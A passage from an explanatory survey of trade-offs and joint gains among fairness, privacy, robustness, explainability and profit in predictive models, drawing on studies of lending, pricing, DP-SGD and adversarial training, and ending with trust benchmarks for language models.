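(A more widely quoted figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two were equally ill at the threshold. It used patients' actual illnesses, which no model could know in advance.)

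Whether the change is a joint gain depends on the health system's goal. The second model is about a quarter worse at finding the most expensive patients, but it is fairer and better at directing help to the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues report that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations and do not reduce costs overall, which suggests that helping the sickest is closer to the true goal. However, they did not measure the effect on the hospital's finances.

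Checking for this kind of error doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) re-examined the same case and found that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased outcome to predict.

### Decisions that affect later profits

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 6 on each default, so it should lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 86%. It believes from old records that 75% of a certain group would repay, so it refuses them all. The true figure is now 90%, but the lender never finds out.

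If a fairness rule made the lender grant 1,000 loans to this group, it would expect to lose 750 units but would earn 300. Its next model would be trained on those loans and would approve such applicants without the rule. But if the old records were right, the lender would lose 750 units, and it can't find out whether they were right without lending to some of these applicants. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) describes a related loss. Rejected applicants who would have to improve their finances by an unrealistic amount may give up, including some who would have become good borrowers.

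A model's decisions can also change the people it assesses. In Coate and Loury's economic model of hiring, workers decide whether to acquire a skill that employers can't observe directly. If employers expect few skilled workers in a group, they hire fewer people from it, its members have less reason to train, and the low expectation proves correct. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Zhu (2023), in *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination*, assumes that the employer's expectations come from a machine-learning model, which a regulator can write rules about. Zhu proves that requiring equal opportunity then ends statistical discrimination, whereas affirmative action may not. A better-trained workforce might raise the employer's profit, but this isn't guaranteed.

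### Fair prices when demand is uncertain

Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, work out when a fairness rule helps a seller that has misjudged its customers. The seller has two groups of customers. At price $p$, demand from group $g$ is $a_g + b_g p$, where $a_g$ is the size of the market and $b_g$, a negative number, is the sensitivity to price. The seller knows $a_g$ but has to estimate $b_g$ from past sales. With $\hat{b}_g$ for the estimate and $c$ for the cost of one item, it then charges the price that maximises its estimated profit:

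$$p_g = -\frac{a_g}{2\hat{b}_g} + \frac{c}{2}$$

In one example, both markets have size 1 and the item costs nothing to make. The second group's true sensitivity is $-0.25$, so the best price for it is 2. The seller estimates the sensitivity at $-0.232$ and so charges 2.16. A rule that caps prices at 2 would have the following effects on this group, where consumer surplus is the value that customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

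| | Profit the seller expects | Actual profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (price 2.16) | 1.078 | 0.994 | 0.425 |
| Cap at 2 | 1.072 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The cap raises profit by 0.6% and consumer surplus by 18%. Using its own demand model, the seller would expect a small loss, much as a lender with mislabelled records may wrongly conclude that fairness reduces accuracy. A cap well below 2 would reduce profit, and so would any binding cap if the seller had estimated demand correctly or was already charging too little.

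A price cap has the same effect whether the seller builds it into its demand estimates or applies it afterwards to prices, but a limit on the price difference between groups does not. If the seller knows demand exactly, it earns more by applying the limit to prices, because it can then choose the most profitable prices the limit allows. If its demand estimates contain errors, building the limit into them can correct some of the errors and increase profit. With equal markets and similar past prices, a mild limit built into the estimates leads to lower prices for both groups than the same limit applied afterwards. The lower prices raise profit if the seller has underestimated customers' price sensitivity and reduce it if the seller has overestimated it. This compares only two ways of applying a fairness rule, so it doesn't show that either earns more than having no rule.

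Elmachtoub and colleagues also studied a common trust metric, equal prediction error in both groups, and found worse results. With unlimited data, the seller can equalise the errors only by making its model less accurate for the group it predicts better, which reduces profit. Often two different models meet the requirement equally well, but one lowers the price for that group and the other raises it. Standard software returns whichever model it happens to find.

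### Less investment in accuracy

Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) argue in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that a fairness rule can reduce profit by more than the constraint argument suggests, because the firm will also spend less on improving its model. They compare two rules. Equal treatment requires the same cut-off score for everyone, which is roughly how they read current US law. Equal opportunity, which gives good applicants the same chance in both groups, usually means a lower cut-off for the protected group.

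In their model a lender chooses how much effort $s$ to spend on learning to tell good applicants from bad ones. Good applicants' scores are spread evenly between $\gamma s$ and 1, and bad applicants' scores between 0 and $1-\gamma s$. More effort therefore separates them better, but $\gamma$ is smaller for the protected group, so the same effort achieves less there. Suppose $\gamma s$ is 0.4 for the regular group and 0.2 for the protected group. If bad loans are not too costly, the lender's best cut-offs have these results:

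| | Good applicants approved, regular group | Good applicants approved, protected group | Bad applicants approved, protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity, same effort | 67% | 67% | 42% |
| Equal opportunity, a quarter less effort | 43% | 43% | 25% |

If the lender's effort stays the same, equal opportunity helps the protected group. But it makes the lender accept more bad loans whenever it approves more people, so effort earns the lender less and the lender reduces it. Once effort has fallen by more than a sixth, fewer good applicants from the protected group get loans than under equal treatment. Fu and colleagues prove that effort and profit are never higher under equal opportunity than under equal treatment, and that good applicants in the protected group can also be worse off if lending to the group is risky enough.

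As evidence that models learn less about protected groups, they use 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. Their best algorithm predicted repayment with 73% accuracy for men and 65% for women. However, the lender in their economic model can only choose how much effort to make overall. A real lender could spend money on better data about the protected group, as De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, and an equal-opportunity rule might give it more reason to do so. The result also compares equal opportunity with equal treatment, which is itself a constraint, rather than with having no rule.

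Fu and colleagues and Zhu reach such different conclusions about equal opportunity largely because in Zhu's model workers respond to it by deciding whether to train, while in Fu and colleagues' model the firm responds by deciding how much to learn. Even when Fu and colleagues let the protected group improve until it had as many good applicants as the regular group, the firm still made less effort under equal opportunity.

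### Advertisers and customers who react

Job advertisements often reach fewer women than men, even when employers don't intend it. One reason is that retailers outbid employers for women's attention. In *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, Yuan, Aseri and colleagues modelled two remedies, allowing for advertisers changing their spending in response. Making an employer bid the same amount for everyone can weaken competition between advertisers and widen the gap. If the platform also tops up the employer's bids until men and women see the advertisement equally often, the gap closes and the platform's revenue may rise.

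A simple auction shows where the extra revenue could come from. Suppose the winner pays the second-highest bid, a retailer bids 8 to reach a woman, and an employer bids 5. The retailer wins and pays 5. If the platform raises the employer's bid to 7, the retailer still wins but pays 7. To make exposure equal, the platform must sometimes raise the employer's bid above 8, and it may earn less then. The platform's extra revenue in this example comes from the retailer, so a fairness policy that is profitable for the platform may not be profitable for its business customers.

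Shoppers may also react by leaving. *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms* (Su and Li, 2026) models a monopoly platform that charges fees to both buyers and sellers. Buyers who would pay more for the service dislike being charged more than others, and some leave if the difference grows. Each lost order costs the platform the seller's fee as well as the buyer's. Suppose a platform raises its fee for 100 regular customers from 10 to 12 and 12 of them leave. Their fees then bring in 1,056 instead of 1,000, but the platform also loses the sellers' fees on 12 orders. If sellers pay 3 per order, that loss is 36 and the platform is still 20 better off, but if they pay 8, the loss is 96 and it ends up 40 worse off.

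Su and Li conclude that platforms with more to earn from sellers will charge buyers more equal prices, even if no rule requires it. The effect is weaker if other buyers enjoy paying less than their peers, and it disappears if nobody notices the price difference. Su and Li think the effect may explain why Takeaway.com says it doesn't tailor its prices while Uber Eats does, but two companies are too few to test the theory.

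### Fairness defined by profit

Fairness and profit may agree partly because of how bias is defined. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that under most definitions, bias amounts to a departure from profit maximisation. In Kasy's example, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees predicted to add most to profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives, which might limit their work outside regular hours. An economist who inspects the algorithm finds no discrimination, since it maximises profit as intended.

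Kasy backs the argument with a theorem. Suppose a good hire is worth 1 to an employer, a bad hire is worth 0, and the wage is $w$. Let $L$ be the profit per applicant that the employer loses compared with one that makes no mistakes. Then for good applicants ($y=1$) and for bad ones ($y=0$), the gap between two groups' chances of being hired is limited:

$$\big|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y, A=a)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y, A=b)\big| \le \frac{L}{\min(w,1-w)}\left(\frac{1}{P(A=a,Y=y)}+\frac{1}{P(A=b,Y=y)}\right)$$

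As $L$ approaches zero, the gap also approaches zero, and the employer satisfies separation. A similar bound applies to sufficiency. So an employer that made fewer costly mistakes would tend to score better on both criteria, even if it did not care about the disadvantaged group and that group ended up no better off. Kasy would rather measure how decisions affect people's welfare.

The theorem places little limit on the models that firms use. With two groups of equal size, in which half the applicants are good, and a wage of 0.5, the gap can be at most 0.16 if the employer misjudges 2% of applicants. If it misjudges 10%, the limit is 0.8, which allows almost any gap. Fu and colleagues put the accuracy of models that predict loan defaults at 70 to 80%, which raises the limit above 1, so it rules out nothing. Separation and profit can therefore still conflict when prediction is imperfect, as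 they do for Fu and colleagues' lender. Kasy's objection is stronger where a firm improves its fairness score by correcting its own errors, as in the examples of unrepresentative data and outdated records.

Kasy notes that independence is an exception because it requires equal approval rates even when the groups differ in profitability. An employer with perfect foresight would violate it whenever one group had a smaller share of good applicants.

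### Accurate predictions and earlier injustice

Some conflicts remain after a firm has corrected its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe cases where the data predict outcomes poorly for one group, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to lower it for the other group. Better data can often resolve this, but the firm has to pay for them.

More data cannot fix unfairness when a prediction is accurate but the fact it predicts results from injustice. Amazon once offered free same-day delivery in areas with many members of its Prime subscription service. This left out mainly Black neighbourhoods, including some where Amazon served every neighbourhood around them. The office-supply chain Staples set online prices partly by how far a customer lived from competitors' stores. Customers with low incomes often lived farther away and so paid more. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both practices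 unfair even if the companies had estimated demand correctly.

The demand model of Elmachtoub and colleagues can illustrate how much a seller loses by charging everyone the same price. Suppose customers who live far from any competitor have a price sensitivity of $-0.25$ and those who live near one have a sensitivity of $-0.5$. A seller that knows both figures charges the first group 2 and the second group 1, and earns 1.50 in total. If it has to charge everyone the same, its best price is 1.33 and it earns 1.33, which is 11% less. Total consumer surplus rises by more than the seller loses, from 0.75 to 1.00, but customers who live near a competitor pay a third more.

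## Laboratory experiments on predictive models

Researchers test how improving one trust metric affects others by training two models on the same data, applying a method to only one of them to improve that metric, and comparing their other scores. These experiments measure the size of the effect on particular data, which theorems often do not determine. Most use public data sets and measure accuracy rather than profit.

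Cresswell's 2025 review covers every pair among five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which means that a model reports how sure it is. One popular method for this, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A larger set means a less certain model. For each pair, Cresswell looked for examples of each property harming the other, and found one in all 20 cases.

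| Improving | Harm to fairness | Harm to privacy | Harm to robustness | Harm to explanations | Harm to uncertainty estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | – | Model memorises more about small groups | Groups given more weight become easier to attack | Rebalanced data distort which inputs seem important | Larger sets |
| Privacy | Accuracy falls most for small groups | – | Model becomes easier to fool | Lower fidelity | Larger sets |
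| Robustness | Wider accuracy gaps between classes | Easier to tell whose data was used | – | Lower fidelity for some data other than images | Larger sets |
| Explainability | Fidelity differs between groups | Explanations reveal training data | Attackers can change an explanation without changing the prediction | – | Explanations vary at random |
| Uncertainty quantification | Sets help some groups more than others | Sets reveal training data | Attackers can make sets miss the right answer | A set is harder to explain than one answer | – |

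The table can't show how common these harms are, because Cresswell deliberately collected negative interactions. The review also mentions a few cases where improving one metric helped another. For example, one study found that private training improved robustness, and adversarial training often makes the features that image models use easier for people to interpret. Some entries in the table are measured losses, while the difficulty of explaining a set of answers is more of an extra task for developers. Researchers have studied the mechanism closely for three of the entries: private training and small groups, adversarial training and accuracy gaps, and adversarial defences and privacy.

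### Private training and small groups

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which shows how to change the network to reduce its error on that example. Gradients tend to be larger for examples that the network gets badly wrong. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so these examples have the most influence.

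That influence is a privacy risk, because one person's record can leave a visible mark on the model. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits the influence by clipping, which means shortening every gradient longer than a bound $S$ to length $S$. It then adds random noise. For a batch of $b$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the network changes in proportion to

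$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right)$$

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested how differential privacy affects a network's accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Without clipping or noise, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With clipping alone or noise alone, it recognised 93% of the 8s. With both, it recognised 77% of the 8s but 98% of the 2s.

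The lengths of the gradients help to explain this. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used both clipping and noise, the average gradient length for the common digits fell from 23 to 11 during training. For the 8s it rose to 170 and was still 110 at the end. Clipping limited every gradient to a length of 1, so an 8 that would have had ten times the influence of another digit had the same influence instead. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, and the noise was large enough to obscure much of their contribution. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that noise alone did less damage because the unclipped gradients of the 8s were long enough to outweigh it.

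The network's privacy guarantee was fairly weak. With an epsilon of 6.23, one person's record could multiply the probability of a result by up to about 500. The gap between the two digits was at least 20 percentage points at every privacy level tested, compared with under 3 without privacy. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised epsilon, and longer training didn't help.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in tweets and in pictures of faces, plants and animals. In the face test, a network learned to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. The private model recognised reptiles well even though they were relatively rare in the wildlife pictures, so group size was not the only factor.

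The size of these gaps is a poor guide to what a firm should expect, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov created the imbalance in the digits, faces and tweets artificially and made the tweets easier to classify by adding a telltale emoji to most of them. They measured only gaps in accuracy, so the results don't show how private training affects independence, separation or sufficiency.

### Adversarial training and difficult classes

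Adversarial training is the main defence against inputs altered to fool a model. At each step, the program alters the training images, within a permitted limit, to fool the current network, and then trains the network on the altered images.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. The effects were very uneven across classes, even though no class was rare.

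| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, ordinary training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training raised the error on cats by 23.5 points and the error on cars by 4.3. Cats also gained the least protection.

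Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a model of two classes, one of which is harder to classify because it is more spread out. In a simplified version, each image has one measurement. The measurements follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in the hard class, and one with mean −2 and standard deviation 1 in the easy class. The classes are equally common, and an attacker can shift any measurement by 1. A classifier chooses a cut-off and assigns everything above it to the hard class.

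| Cut-off that minimises | Error, hard class | Error, easy class | Error under attack, hard class | Error under attack, easy class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors (−0.34) | 12% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Errors under attack (0.24) | 19% | 1% | 35% | 11% |

An attack pushes the two classes towards each other. The easy class is tightly packed and the hard class is thinly spread, so raising the cut-off a little corrects more errors in the easy class than it adds in the hard class. This lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23%, but raises the hard class's error both with and without an attack.

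In this example the easy class gains ordinary accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 even cars lost some. The model therefore explains why some classes fare worse than others, but not why accuracy fell for every class in the table. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports similar gaps between classes across data sets, network designs and training schedules, and attributes them partly to classes that look alike. According to *GF-Score* (2026), the 2020 study found gaps in robust accuracy of more than 30 points.

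Whether this is a fairness problem depends on what the classes are. Fairness concerns gaps between groups such as men and women, but the classes in a lending model would be people who repay and people who default. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less well than others, but they tested only classes of objects and digits.

### Adversarial defences and training data

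A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on a hospital's patient records, correctly identifying a member reveals that the person was a patient there. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so a simple attack guesses "member" whenever the confidence exceeds a threshold. If half the records are members, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

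In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran such attacks on models with six kinds of defence. Three, including adversarial training, train the model on simulated attacks. The other three, including interval bound propagation, are verifiable defences, which calculate a limit on the harm that any permitted change could do and train the model to keep that limit low.

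| Images and training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on new images under attack | Correct guesses about membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Yale faces, ordinary | 98.3% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| Yale faces, interval bounds | 85.8% | 69.7% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
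| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, interval bounds | 86.3% | 78.4% | 52.7% |

Adversarial training is meant to keep a network's answers stable when any image is slightly altered, but it can enforce this only for the training images. On CIFAR-10, the defended network withstood attacks on 96% of the images it had trained on but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can use this difference to guess whether an image was in the training set, by altering it slightly and checking whether the network stays confident. When Song and colleagues trained against larger alterations, raising the permitted change from 2 to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, correct guesses rose from 67% to 76%.

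The classes that lost the most accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiment may also lose the most privacy. With a more elaborate attack, Song and colleagues correctly guessed whether an image was in the training data for 91% of the images in the most exposed class and 69% in the least exposed. In CIFAR-10's standard numbering, these classes are cats and cars, respectively.

Cresswell's statement that all six defences made membership attacks more successful is true for the Yale faces but not for Fashion-MNIST, where the three verifiable defences made them less successful. With interval bounds, robustness and privacy both improved while accuracy fell by 6 percentage points. Song and colleagues attribute the improved privacy to the network's poor fit to its training images, which left little difference between training images and new ones for an attacker to use. To test this explanation, they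 used a verifiable defence to train a network on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, few enough for it to fit well. Membership attacks were then more successful than they were against an ordinarily trained network.

Song and colleagues set the threshold in all these attacks to the value that produced the most correct guesses. A real attacker would have to estimate that value and might do worse, although a cleverer attack could do better. The results also don't contradict the theorems showing that robustness leads to privacy, because those theorems concern tampering with training records.

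### Fairness and robustness in comment moderation

Making a model robust to changes in the data can also make it fairer when it would otherwise rely on a misleading link between a group and an outcome. Adragna and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, studied models that flag toxic comments on news articles. In their source data, human raters had labelled as toxic about 28% of the comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 11% of all comments. A model trained on such data may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

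Adragna and colleagues exaggerated the link between mentions of a group and toxicity in their data. Of the comments mentioning a group, 80% were toxic in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% were toxic in the test set. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a model for using signals whose relation to the outcome differs between training sets. Because the link differed slightly between the two training sets, the method penalised the model for using it.

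| Group mentioned | Accuracy, data like the training data | Accuracy, shifted data | Gap in error rates, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% → 80.6% | 48.2% → 58.1% | 49.6 → 29.8 points |
| Muslims | 84.7% → 81.1% | 48.6% → 57.0% | 48.8 → 32.5 points |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% → 78.7% | 55.7% → 60.5% | 38.2 → 23.6 points |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% → 80.3% | 63.0% → 62.5% | 26.9 → 25.0 points |

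(Each cell gives ordinary training first and the invariant method second.)

For the first three groups, accuracy and fairness both improved on the shifted data. A firm that tested the model only on data like its training data would have seen accuracy fall by 4 to 6 points. For comments about LGBTQ people, the gap in how often the model flagged comments (the measure for independence) grew from 2.3 to 4.3 points, while the gap in error rates shrank.

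The improved models were still poor. Half the test comments were toxic, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Adragna and colleagues had also tuned the settings partly on the test data, which a firm can't do with future data. They found that the invariant method relied mainly on comment length, and its accuracy fell to 50% when they removed that information. Length might be of little use on a site that limits how much people can write. The experiment shows that removing a misleading signal can improve accuracy and fairness together, but the signal that replaced it was unreliable.

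### Fairer choices at almost no cost in accuracy

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) used data without altering it to introduce bias. They studied four settings in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people, buildings or projects and wanted a model to choose which ones to help.

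| Setting | Chosen at a time | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 people | White and non-white residents |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Limited by staff | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 pupils | Pupils over the usual age for their grade and others |
| Help for school projects seeking donations, United States | 1,000 projects | Poorer schools and others |

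The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of the people the model chose who turned out to need help. They measured fairness as the ratio of recall between groups, where recall is the share of people in need whom the model chose. Equal recall is the same as equal opportunity. The models they would have chosen for accuracy alone had large gaps in recall, from 50% higher for white residents in the Kansas data to a 250% difference in the El Salvador data.

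To fix this, they gave each group its own cut-off score. They set the cut-offs on one period's data so that recall was equal across groups and the total number chosen stayed the same, then tested them on a later period. The gaps in recall shrank substantially in all four settings, and precision never changed by more than 1 percentage point. The differences in precision were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). High p-values don't prove there was no loss, and some of the tests covered few time periods, but a difference of at most 1 point is small in practice.

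Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of precision was small because the organisations could help so few people. Suppose a program selects 500 people, then moves 40 of those places from one group to another. Those who lose their places had the lowest scores among the people chosen from their group, but 50% of them need help. Those who gain places scored just below the other group's cut-off, and 47% of them need help. The list then includes about one fewer person who needs help, so precision falls by about a quarter of a percentage point.

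If the program could fund most applicants, the cut-offs would fall among low scores, where few people are in need, and closing the same gap might require moving many more places. Rodolfa and colleagues also expect larger losses where the data predict need much less accurately for one group than for others. They did not test either prediction directly in a setting with large losses.

Every model the researchers trained on the Kansas data was unfair before they adjusted the cut-offs, so the county could not have solved the problem by picking the fairest of several equally accurate models. Separate cut-offs for each group also require the organisation to use race or another group trait in its decisions, which would conflict with the equal-treatment rule that Fu and colleagues describe for US lenders.

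### Models scored on several metrics

Experiments on two metrics can miss harm to a third. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues at IBM, 2021) compared four common types of model on eight data sets, mostly about money or health. No type did well on every metric. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most accurate on seven data sets, but its explanations were often among the least faithful. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, usually had the most faithful explanations but was more vulnerable to inputs designed to cause errors. Random forests, another combination of trees, were seldom the best on any metric but did fairly well on most.

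Singh and colleagues also tried reweighing, a fairness intervention that gives some combinations of group and outcome more weight in training. It substantially reduced the gap in approval rates in every case. Accuracy fell slightly for the two tree-based model types and often more for neural networks. Adversarial robustness also tended to fall, sometimes markedly, though in a few cases it rose. A possible reason for the falls, which Cresswell cites from other research, is that fairness interventions can leave training examples closer to the boundary between approval and refusal, where a smaller change is enough to flip the decision. However, Singh and colleagues' robustness scores are rough because each run attacked only 20 records.

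In *A Comprehensive Sustainable Framework for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Pagliari, Hill and colleagues (2024) at JPMorgan and Imperial College London searched for models that balance accuracy with fairness, privacy, interpretability and carbon emissions. They made the models private by training them on artificial records generated under differential privacy, a method that works with any type of model. Their results show how much the loss in accuracy from improving fairness varies. Each table cell gives accuracy, followed by the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

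| Data | Most accurate model | Model with the smallest gap | Model chosen with equal weight on each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 86.1%, 0.167 | 76.7%, 0 | 76.7%, 0 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 67.1%, 0.095 | 46.0%, 0 | 61.4%, 0.007 |
| Law students | 94.9%, 0.003 | 94.6%, 0 | 94.6%, 0 |
| Loan default | 99.9%, 0.013 | 74.5%, 0 | 84.8%, 0.0003 |
| Hospital patients | 97.7%, 0.026 | 25.5%, 0 | 95.6%, 0.005 |

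The middle column exaggerates the loss of accuracy. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero, and an accuracy of 25.5% suggests that the search found such a model. On the hospital data, a model with a gap of 0.005 lost only 2 points of accuracy. The loan data also look unusual, because 99.9% is far above the 70 to 80% that Fu and colleagues report for predicting defaults.

The most accurate model on the law-student data was a neural network. Replacing it with a model made of decision trees closed the small gap between groups, lowered epsilon from 10.5 to 2 and cut emissions by a factor of about 130. Pagliari and colleagues also rated the new model easier to interpret. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points, so the change came close to improving all five metrics.

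Combining separate defences is harder. Adversarial training creates altered copies of each example, while DP-SGD has to compute and clip a gradient for each example. Cresswell notes that using both greatly increases training time and memory use, and that developers also have to account for how much of the privacy guarantee the copies use up. Rabanser (2025) had more success combining privacy with uncertainty estimates in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Many methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer became worse under differential privacy, but one that compares the model's predictions at different stages of training continued to work well, and it fits the privacy guarantee without changes to the training.

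The order in which a firm checks its models matters too. Cresswell describes a fictional bank whose compliance team approves a credit card model as fair. The privacy team then asks for better protection, so the developers retrain the model with DP-SGD, and nobody repeats the fairness test. Months later the bank learns that the new model disadvantages women. A bank could prevent this problem by rerunning every test after each change.

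### What decides the direction

The starting model can matter more than the intervention. In the American mortgage applications that Singh and colleagues used, lenders had approved 94.1% of white applicants and 85.7% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91. The ratio was 0.95 with gradient boosting but only a quarter with logistic regression. A bank that uses logistic regression might therefore improve both fairness and accuracy by switching to gradient boosting, while a bank that has already switched has little left to gain.

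Methods that provide similar privacy can also differ in how much they harm small groups. *SoK* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, compares DP-SGD with a method called PATE, which trains several "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. The noisy votes serve as labels for training a final model. At similar privacy levels, PATE harmed small groups less than DP-SGD did, especially when the number of teachers was well chosen. Researchers have also reduced the harm from DP-SGD by using a different clipping bound for each group, though this does not guarantee equal accuracy.

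The same method can have opposite effects on different data. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that DP-SGD did not always reduce accuracy more for the minority group on two data sets about adults' income and occupation. In one case accuracy fell more for men than for women, although the ordinary model had been less accurate for women. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) cites work that links greater accuracy loss to groups with larger gradients, which are not necessarily the smallest groups.

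Xu and colleagues saw a similar difference when they tried to repair adversarial training. Their program repeatedly checked the error rate in each class, gave more weight to classes with high rates, and trained the model against larger alterations of examples from those classes.

| | Average error | Worst class | Average error under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5% → 17.0% | 33.8% → 26.8% | 56.4% → 52.7% | 82.7% → 69.5% |
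| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.4% → 7.7% | 19.8% → 12.8% | 46.4% → 43.9% | 73.7% → 64.0% |

The repair improved all four figures on the house-number data set but raised the average error on CIFAR-10, so a developer can't assume that a joint gain on one data set will carry over to another. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found that a simpler adjustment of class weights lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

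Finally, the result depends on how privacy is measured. Fairness interventions can make ordinary membership attacks less successful because the model treats groups more alike. Cresswell cites research in which the same kind of intervention made models more vulnerable to attackers who take groups into account. A test that used only the ordinary attack would have shown fairness and privacy improving together.

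Improving a model on one measure of fairness can also make it worse on another. Suppose a model gives a set of possible answers for each case, and the set includes the right answer 92% of the time for one group and 85% for another. A developer can raise the second figure to 92% by making that group's sets larger. But Cresswell and colleagues found in experiments that people who use the sets to make decisions are less accurate when the sets are larger. Equalising how often the sets include the right answer can therefore widen the gap between the groups in the accuracy of the final decisions.

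In *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues trained models on the same records of 1,000 German loan applicants to maximise both accuracy and fairness between men and women, changing only which of six fairness measures they used. Some measures produced a trade-off, but with others, training for both goals found an accurate and fair model that training for accuracy alone had missed.

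## Laboratory experiments on language models

Language models such as GPT-4 write text, often in response to prompts that have no single right answer. Testers therefore prompt a model in ways meant to expose a particular fault, then score its responses using a fixed rule, a second model or human readers. The result depends on which prompts the testers choose and which responses they count as good.

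### How testers score trust

In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided trust in language models into eight dimensions. They built tests for six and found the other two, transparency and accountability, too difficult to test.

| Dimension | Typical test | Response that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | A question that contains a factual error | Points out the error |
| Safety | A request for harmful help, sometimes disguised | Refuses |
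| Fairness | A statement containing a stereotype | Disagrees |
| Robustness | The same task with small changes to the wording | Stays the same |
| Privacy | A request for someone's personal details | Refuses |
| Machine ethics | A description of someone's conduct | Judges it correctly |

These scores share names with the metrics for predictive models but measure different things. Privacy here concerns what a model discloses in conversation, and fairness doesn't mean equal approval or error rates. So the theorems about fairness criteria and differential privacy don't apply directly. Later benchmarks, such as *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), use the same six dimensions.

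### Comparing models with each other

Sun, Huang and colleagues tested 16 models and found that the more trustworthy ones tended to be more useful and often ranked high on leaderboards of general ability. They used "usefulness" to mean ability at language tasks, which is closer to accuracy than to profit. Some of the link between trustworthiness and usefulness comes from the tests themselves, since a model has to understand language well to recognise a stereotype.

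A positive correlation between usefulness and safety across models doesn't show that a developer can improve both at once. Suppose a small developer can build a model that scores 60 for usefulness and 50 for safety, or one that scores 55 and 58. A richer developer can build one that scores 85 and 75, or one that scores 80 and 83. Whichever models they pick, the richer developer's model scores higher on both, so the correlation is positive. Yet each developer has to give up 5 points of usefulness to gain 8 points of safety.

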